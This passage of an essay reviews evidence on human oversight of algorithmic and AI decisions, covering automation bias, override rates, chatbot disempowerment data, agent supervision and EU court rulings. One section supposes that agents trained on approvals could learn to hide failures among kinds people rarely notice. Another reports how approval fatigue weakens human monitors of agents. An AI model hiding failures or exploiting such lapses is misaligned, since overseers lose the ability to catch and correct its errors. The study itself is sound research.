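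Governments have mostly written their rules as if people could review algorithms' decisions effectively. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green concluded that most of the evidence showed people couldn't do what the policies required of them, and that the policies made faulty algorithms look safe.

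Reviewers erred by overriding algorithms as well as by trusting them too much. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, but American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. The judges also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. They had control over the outcome, and Green thinks they typically used it in ways that made decisions worse.

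Green also mentions an exception, which shows that human review can sometimes work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model helps child-welfare staff decide which families to investigate, and an evaluation found that the staff overrode many of its errors.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model they knew might discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. The researchers had earlier paid 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose which person to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs drawn from this group. They earned more if the person they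 picked had done many sums or repaid a lot.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups that saw grades which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

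The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the biased one.

But the biased model still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who saw the biased model's grades favoured men. The biased grades also made them less likely to choose Italians. With the fair model, the difference between men and women disappeared. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes the professionals as averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias. That fairly describes how they treated the advice in general, but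 even a weak influence produces discrimination if it nearly always pushes in the same direction.

The professionals' own preferences also affected whom they chose about as much with a model as without one. So they kept some control over the outcome, but this didn't protect the applicants, who were exposed to the professionals' prejudices as well as the model's bias. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

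The stakes were only a few euros, and a recruiter who has to work with the person they hire might be more careful. But the participants make such decisions for a living, and the biased model influenced them despite an explicit warning about discrimination.

### How often advice misleads people

Asking people for their own answer first is the best way to see what advice does. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology experiment, medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one, so the experts would have made nine fewer errors by keeping their first answers.

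This amounts to a reported automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The rate understates the problem because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, and so could not have misled them. A more informative measure would be how often experts gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in more often, but it made their errors larger.

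*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found error rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in its two samples. It counted only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how often people miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. The benefits official may therefore be less prone to automation bias than those nine studies suggest, although people in real jobs can also be in a hurry.

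### What override rates can show

Governments often know how many decisions their staff overrule but not how many of those decisions were wrong. Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has reported domestic violence is likely to suffer more of it. The score helps determine what protection she gets. Officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times report carried by The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a 2014 study with the same figure, so the figure may be quite old.

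In Poland, a scoring system introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups, each eligible for different kinds of help. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, job centre staff overrode just under 1% of its results.

These figures suggest that nobody was really reviewing the decisions, but they don't prove it. If a system made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and got 100 wrong, two reviewers could each override 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, the same rate as in Spain, with very different results. One might pick cases at random. About a tenth of those would be wrong, so this reviewer would fix about five errors and spoil about 45 correct decisions. The other might read the files, catch 45 errors and spoil five correct decisions.

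| Reviewer | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Picks at random | about 5 | about 45 | about 140 |
| Reads the files | 45 | 5 | 60 |

The random reviewer has direct control over every case, yet leaves more errors than there would be without any review. A person is deciding, but the decisions don't depend on any reason that matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, accounts for this by counting oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, including the harm that reviewers cause.

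A very low override rate isn't proof of failure either. If a system were right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of its results. If all errors were equally bad, overrides would help only when more than half of them were correct. But in Spain, failing to protect a woman in danger is far worse than sending a patrol she doesn't need. If it were ten times as bad, officers would do more good than harm by raising scores as long as more than one in 11 of the women whose scores they raised were in danger.

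The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women in Spain whose risk VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. About 85% of women with active cases in late 2024 had scores indicating little risk, compared with 56% of the women in the review, so the score probably did carry some information. To judge the officers, we would need to know how many of the 55 files contained evidence that should have made an officer raise the score.

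An external audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, provides better evidence. According to text from the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked. A woman is in no less danger when the police are busy, so something other than the evidence was affecting these decisions. The women could hardly make up for this themselves, since only 35% knew their score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*.

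In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a replacement, VioGén 2. Officers have to enter more information, some women get personalised protection plans, and the software can no longer label anyone as facing no risk. Removing that label is probably a more reliable safeguard than expecting officers to override it.

Polish job centre staff had clearer reasons for not overriding the score. They had little time, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. But the low override rate may understate their influence. They had to choose which of 22 set answers matched each person's account of their main obstacle to finding work, so they could affect the score before the computer calculated it. An average override rate also hides differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch describes some where staff in effect left the final decision to the computer and others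 where the score was only part of a broader assessment.

Poland abolished profiling rather than replace the scoring system with a better-supervised one. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* reports that this happened in June 2019, after a court ruling and criticism from auditors, and describes how the process had become routine.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Reviewers often have too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment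 in which 2,784 people checked suggestions they believed came from AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took more effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI.

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first may also anchor on it, meaning they start from that answer and adjust too little. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Accuracy fell for experienced radiologists as well as beginners, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

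Explaining the machine's answer doesn't reliably solve this. In another experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for imaginary patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. Practice may not help much either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

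Some mistakes never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which results the system passes on to people. If the city underpays benefits to a household with a low score, even a skilled official won't find out if the system never sends them the file. The files officials do receive may also omit important facts, such as why somebody's wages are irregular.

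Reviewers who spot a mistake may lack the authority to correct it. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people notices of supposed welfare debts, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices rather than their accuracy. European data protection authorities have said that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't count as human involvement, but it is hard to tell from a signature whether the official had any choice.

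These problems need different solutions. Giving officials more time won't help if their managers forbid overrides, nor will more authority help if they never see the right files.

### How reviewing AI can weaken reviewers

Even a reviewer who starts with enough time, skill and authority may not stay capable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job while taking away the practice they need to stay good at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to sum up its argument that AI agents make this problem worse.

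An AI agent may plan a task, search files, use other software and change its plan faster than anyone can follow, stopping now and then to ask for permission. After approving dozens of harmless requests, people stop reading them closely, a pattern researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced software developers take shortcuts too. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also write less code themselves and become less familiar with the code they are supposed to check.

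Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could become a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve work because it comes with a confident summary. If a company counts those approvals as successes and trains its agents on them, the agents learn to produce summaries that are easy to approve, and reviewers have even less reason to look closely. An agent might also learn which kinds of failures people rarely notice and hide its problems among them. This could happen without anyone intending it if the company rewards approval instead of correct work.

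The evidence for these claims is uneven. Approval fatigue is well known, but the feedback loop is a prediction. Much of the evidence on declining skills comes from self-reports or from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. I would want to see studies that follow reviewers for a year or more and test them without AI along the way, but there is little research of that kind. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks or theory.

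Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that agents are improving slowly enough for people to catch up.

Reviewing an agent's actions gets harder as the agent becomes more reliable. Some think oversight will then matter less, which may be true of the total amount of harm. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 2,000 actions and an official approves 100 actions a day. The official will see about one mistake a month, and could approve everything without reading it and be right 99.95% of the time. Staying alert is difficult when mistakes are this rare, and the official gets almost no practice at recognising them.

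Buijsman and colleagues count skill as part of autonomy at work. So a benefits official who could no longer judge claims without the score would lose some autonomy as well as accuracy, even if the official could still overrule the score.

### Making review work better

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's output. They also recommend regular practice without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks, and keeping review separate from people who benefit when the AI's work is approved. These measures match the causes of failure fairly well. Recording a view first, for instance, should reduce anchoring, and it would show the city how often the score changed an official's mind. But it takes time, which many reviewers lack, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

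Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. When given the usual long record of an agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

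An AI can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led clinicians to miss more cases of the condition they were looking for. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

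Correcting the system may be easier than relying on people to resist it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, replacing the biased model with the fair one removed the gender difference, while warning professionals about the biased model did not. The benefits city could similarly stop the model from counting irregular wages against claimants, instead of asking officials to remember that it does so. The city would still need officials to deal with mistakes that nobody anticipated.

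The city would also have to find out how good its officials are at correcting errors, since plans for using AI often just assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of software that checks American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the software flags. If they corrected only 60%, fewer parts of the country would meet the target for payment errors.

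Planted errors can replace such assumptions with measurements. The city could add ten invented files with known answers to the official's 200 each month, some with a high score on an honest claim and some with a low score on a clearly wrong claim. Over a year, these 120 files would show how often the official caught the model's mistakes and how often they wrongly changed a correct result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge staff. Officials who feared for their jobs might also get better at spotting invented files than at helping real claimants. The city could reduce that risk by using the results to change workloads and training, and by letting officials see the results first.

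## Usage data, interviews and surveys on autonomy with AI

Researchers have to analyse records of people's private conversations with chatbots, or ask people about them, to learn how they seek advice on matters such as marriage or health. These conversations are hard to test with invented material the way a city can test its officials with invented files.

*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, and one co-author were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two authors had worked with Kulveit on gradual disempowerment.

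### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

The paper counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose the claimant in the benefits city asks a chatbot why officials keep opening her file. It might distort her beliefs by wrongly agreeing that one of them has a grudge against her. It might persuade her that standing up for herself matters more than keeping her flat, although she has always put her home first. Or it might write a furious letter that she sends unchanged and then regrets.

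The records rarely showed what people valued or what they did after a conversation ended, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation had features that could lead to it. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about the illness. Every doctor therefore has the potential to disempower patients, although good doctors don't do so.

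One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from none to severe. A severe rating for beliefs could mean that Claude had confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, it meant that the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

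| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The ratings for actions don't fit the paper's definition very well. The definition allows people to defer to others if the result fits their values, but the ratings count deferring whatever the result. If the claimant finds formal letters difficult and has Claude write to her landlord, her employer and her son's school, she could get a high rating even if every letter says exactly what she means.

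The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back to say so.

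The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations and so lowered the average.

Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for this kind of help, and describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. That may be true of someone who wants a second opinion on a text message, but it is less convincing for the roughly one in 300 conversations in which the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. As a company, Anthropic also has an obvious interest in saying that its customers chose what happened to them.

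Anthropic was studying its own product and used Claude to rate Claude's conversations. The researchers compared these ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. If Claude wrongly rated one in 2,000 conversations as severe for beliefs, about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe would be false alarms. The screening also missed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Outsiders can't check the private conversations, but the researchers published their instructions to the model so that other companies could run the same test.

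The company published an unflattering finding about user ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up, as opposed to thumbs down, than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

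Training a chatbot to maximise such ratings could therefore make it worse for users' autonomy. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest made disempowerment neither much more nor much less common.

Moderate and severe potential also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown. One possibility is that users sent fewer complaints about simple failures as chatbots improved, which would make other problems a larger share of the total.

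### What daily users say they gained

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion by talking to people. Between April and July 2025, they studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots daily. Participants recorded videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. In twelve cases, a friend or relative joined for another hour, which helped reveal differences between what participants said and what others had seen. Google, which makes its own chatbot, funded the study and employs several of its authors.

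Participants most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. They described practical gains, such as being able to fix a door, as well as thinking more clearly, handling emotions and getting on with colleagues. A father in Singapore, whom the researchers call Koh, had known nothing about support for his autistic son. After using AI, he could judge whether clinicians knew their field, and he said he no longer felt "out of control".

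Participants cared more about these gains than about mistakes. A business owner called Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she thought AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and said it had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People who were already confident and secure used AI more narrowly, and some reported no gain. Lila, who doubted herself, repeatedly revised emails with a chatbot and then blamed herself for the wasted time. People in Vaccaro's experiment similarly blamed themselves for settings that did nothing.

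### How both findings can be true

The two studies' findings differ partly because one counts conversations, with severe distortion of beliefs in one in 1,300, and the other counts people. If these conversations were spread evenly, someone who had three conversations a day would have about a 57% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. More likely, a small number of people have many of them. A study of 51 people could easily include none of that group, especially as it recruited people who still used chatbots every day, not people who had given up on them.

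The same conversation could also count as a gain in one study and a risk in the other. When a chatbot tells a woman that her partner is manipulative and that she should leave, *Who's in Charge?* may count this as potential to distort her judgement. If she leaves and her life improves, she may tell an interviewer that AI gave her the strength to do it. To know which description is right, the studies would need to find out whether the partner was manipulative and whether she would still stand by her decision after hearing other views, which they generally could not do.

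Prunkl thought that researchers have to ask people whether they endorse their own decisions, and the interviews come closer to this than the conversation records do. But the thumbs-up ratings show the weakness of asking people, since a participant could be happy whether AI has helped or misled them.

The studies are also relevant to different accounts of autonomy. The definition in *Who's in Charge?* is close to an endorsement account, but it also requires accurate beliefs. It is mainly about authenticity, and according to the paper, even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of his situation. Berlin would say that such a prisoner still isn't free. Similarly, the claimant could have an honest, thoughtful conversation with Claude and still lose her rent.

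Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. This definition is closer to Sen's capabilities and to accounts based on control. But they measured how capable people felt, and acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may not last. Travis, who was delighted with AI's help in analysing data, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

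Participants rarely felt that AI gave them more influence over institutions or technology. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, said of AI's effects on society, "I can't stop it". Lovett and Zuehl would consider this the most important result, because people can become much better at running their own lives without becoming joint authors of their institutions. It also resembles Kulveit's relative disempowerment, in which people's lives improve while their influence declines, although interviews from a few months in 2025 can't show whether society is moving that way.

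### How people supervise AI agents

Usage records from AI agents include every approval and interruption, so they are better evidence of users' control than chatbot records are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings.

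People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This would be a move from active control to what Pettit calls virtual control. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit either reading. Users who approve each step can object by refusing permission, but once they switch off permission requests they can object only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if users were paying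 less attention.

People also supervised complex work less. Among businesses that built their own agents on Claude, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These estimates also came from Claude, which had no access to any checks that a business carried out later.

But users may not notice when they need to step in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Like the Spanish police's acceptance of risk scores, this is weak evidence by itself, because most requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

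The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish poor results for human review, since it was explaining why an automated check would replace most requests for permission. But testers did worse as a session went on, which approval fatigue explains better than low stakes do, because the stakes were low from the start.

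Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual actions. A plan contains more to disagree with, but the difference also suggests that people use their control most where they can change what the agent is trying to do. Similarly, officials in the benefits city would probably have more influence if they could reject the way the model selects files than if they had to sign 200 separate decisions.

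The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This helps people stay in control of things they would have missed, but it makes their control depend on the agent's judgement about when to ask.

### What people say they want

The newest large surveys on control over AI are American. The polling organisation Pew ran two. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) covers people's lives in general, and *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) covers medical care. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers public decisions.

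| Survey | Adults and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | 5,023, June 2025 | How much control people think they have in whether AI is used in their lives | Not too much or none 57%, some 30%, quite a bit or a great deal 13% |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 5,023, June 2025 | Whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives | More 61%, comfortable 17%, not sure 21% |
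| Yam and colleagues | 3,488, June 2026 | How much say they have over whether a provider uses AI in their health care | Not too much or none 53%, some 16%, quite a bit or a great deal 17%, not sure 14% |
| Yam and colleagues | 3,488, June 2026 | Whether they would like more say over this | More 63%, comfortable 21%, not sure 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320, June–July 2026 | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |

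Most people want more control over AI in their lives than they think they have. The share who wanted more rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Their sense of how much they had barely changed from August 2024, when 59% answered "not too much" or "none" to the same question (Pew Research Center, 2025).

It is less clear what respondents want when they ask for more control over AI. The question about existing control concerns whether AI is used, while the question about wanting more concerns how it is used. "More control" could mean an off switch, a law or a seat on a panel, and each would satisfy a different account of autonomy.

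People may also be guessing how much say they have. In the health survey, 46% didn't know whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. White adults were more likely to report having little or no say (60%) than Black adults (43%) or Hispanic adults (40%). White patients are unlikely to actually have less influence over their doctors, so the answers may partly reflect how much influence people expect to have.

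Evidence about control at work is weaker. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 57% of workers in an August 2025 survey saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. In separate research on business owners and senior executives, 86% agreed that full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. The article gives no sample size for either result, and no figure for how much say workers want over their employers' AI. Young people in the pollster's focus groups did worry that AI was shifting power towards companies.

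Most Americans seem to want indirect control over public decisions, through a government they don't trust to provide it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. That survey had no question about whether people wanted a part in the decisions themselves.

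Majorities can also want uses of AI that reduce other people's control. In the 2025 Pew survey, 70% said that AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefits claims. That role could be anything from finding duplicate forms to stopping people's rent support, so the answer isn't an endorsement of the benefits city's system. But the claimant could hardly rely on the general wish for more control over AI to protect her.

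### Where wishes and behaviour part

Americans have become more concerned about AI even as more of them use it. The share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly.

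Many of Beacock's participants feared what AI would do to society but had no plans to use it less. They weren't necessarily being hypocritical, because a person who stops using a chatbot loses its help and has almost no effect on how fast AI advances.

In health care, the apparent conflict is mostly about who chooses to use AI. A fifth of adults get medical advice from chatbots, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses them for health finds the information helpful. People can decide when to ask a chatbot and whether to follow its answer, but they can't easily avoid software that their hospital uses without telling them.

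Claude Code's users had control and often gave it up to save time, which is harder to reconcile with a wish for control. They are mostly software developers and may differ from the people Pew surveyed. But the survey questions about wanting more control left out what people would have to give up to get it. A better question would be whether patients would wait two weeks longer for a doctor who let them refuse AI.

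## Court cases and public participation projects

Some people who wanted more say over automated decisions have gone to court, and others have joined public panels. Reports of these efforts can show that an outcome is possible, such as drivers forcing a company to explain why it cut them off, but they are much less useful for showing how often it happens. Most people who lose money or work because of software never sue, and those who do often have the support of a union or charity. Companies also choose which of their consultations to write about. Nobody can rerun a case to see how it would have ended if the people involved had wanted something else, so claims about how much control they had rest partly on guesses.

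### What Article 22 gives people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

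The regulation's text, in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, adds safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights differ a lot in how much power they give:

| What the person can do | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Refuse consent | Direct control, if the organisation has no other legal ground |
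| Obtain human intervention | Control for the reviewer, who may or may not use it in the person's favour |
| Express a point of view | Voice |
| Contest the decision | Influence, and real protection if somebody independent has to correct mistakes |

The right to contest comes closest to what Pettit wanted, but the article doesn't specify who has to hear the challenge. If the department that made the decision hears it, the claimant in the benefits city still depends on that department's goodwill.

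She may not have these rights. A public benefits office would normally rely on the second exception, which covers decisions authorised by law. Article 22 requires such a law to include "suitable measures" to protect people but does not list them, and the Data Protection Commission says only that safeguards may include human intervention. The article therefore guarantees less to a benefits claimant than to someone applying for a credit card.

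Article 22 applies only when a decision is solely automated, so an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. The easiest way to do this is to add someone who approves every decision. In 2023, courts made it harder to avoid Article 22 this way.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer who was denied credit because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which in October 2021 asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU's answer, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was its first interpretation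 of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because any harm to the consumer came from the lender's independent decision. If the court had accepted this, both companies could have used Winner's webs of extenuating circumstances as a legal defence, and applicants could have ended up with nobody to question. The lender could have said that a member of staff made the decision and that it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated scores. SCHUFA would have known, but could have said that it hadn't refused anyone a loan.

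According to the National Law Review, the court rejected the argument. It held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) describes the test as whether lenders give the score a determining role.

This is a good test because it is based on what determined the outcome rather than who signed the letter. But it is hard to apply because, as with the Spanish police, a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that nobody read the files. Comparing similar applicants with different scores would help, but the applicant doesn't have the lender's information.

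The ruling also did not get the consumer a loan. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The benefits city might be in a similar position. If its officials draw strongly on the vendor's score when they withhold rent, a lawyer could argue that the score is the decision, and the city would then need a law that authorises such decisions and protects claimants.

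In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company might tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

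That is almost exactly what the claimant needs to know. It would improve her chances in an appeal but give her no more control over the model.

### Drivers and symbolic reviewers

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers in the Uber case worked in the United Kingdom and belonged to a union, the ADCU, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Some wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their ratings. Ola's drivers asked about its "fraud probability score", their earning profiles and how it allocated rides, according to the same source. Other drivers had lost their Uber accounts, and could no longer work on the app, after the company accused them of fraud.

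The Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several of Uber's processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivations. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court rejected this defence because it found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act". It also held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to justify withholding information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

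BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes four requests for information about deactivations. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused three of them, but that the fourth driver hadn't shown enough to support the request. WageIndicator instead reports that meaningful human intervention took place in all cases. That was the lower court's conclusion in 2021, so WageIndicator probably confused the two rulings.

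The drivers won information rather than the return of their accounts, and Uber continued to decide who could drive. Even getting the information took more work, because a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, according to a Eurofound update. Such information can still be valuable to a union, which can compare many drivers' records and find patterns that no single driver could see.

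The rulings leave companies with a choice between making the human review genuine and explaining the software, and either is better for drivers than a reviewer who only signs off on the software's decision. The law still has a gap, though. If Uber hired reviewers who read every file carefully, it could escape Article 22 altogether, and a driver might then face a harsh reviewer with fewer rights to an explanation.

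A handful of drivers is too few to infer how many of Uber's fraud accusations were false. But the case shows that a company can have people in the loop, and sincerely say so, even when a court can't find that they made any difference.

### Parents who could appeal and still lose

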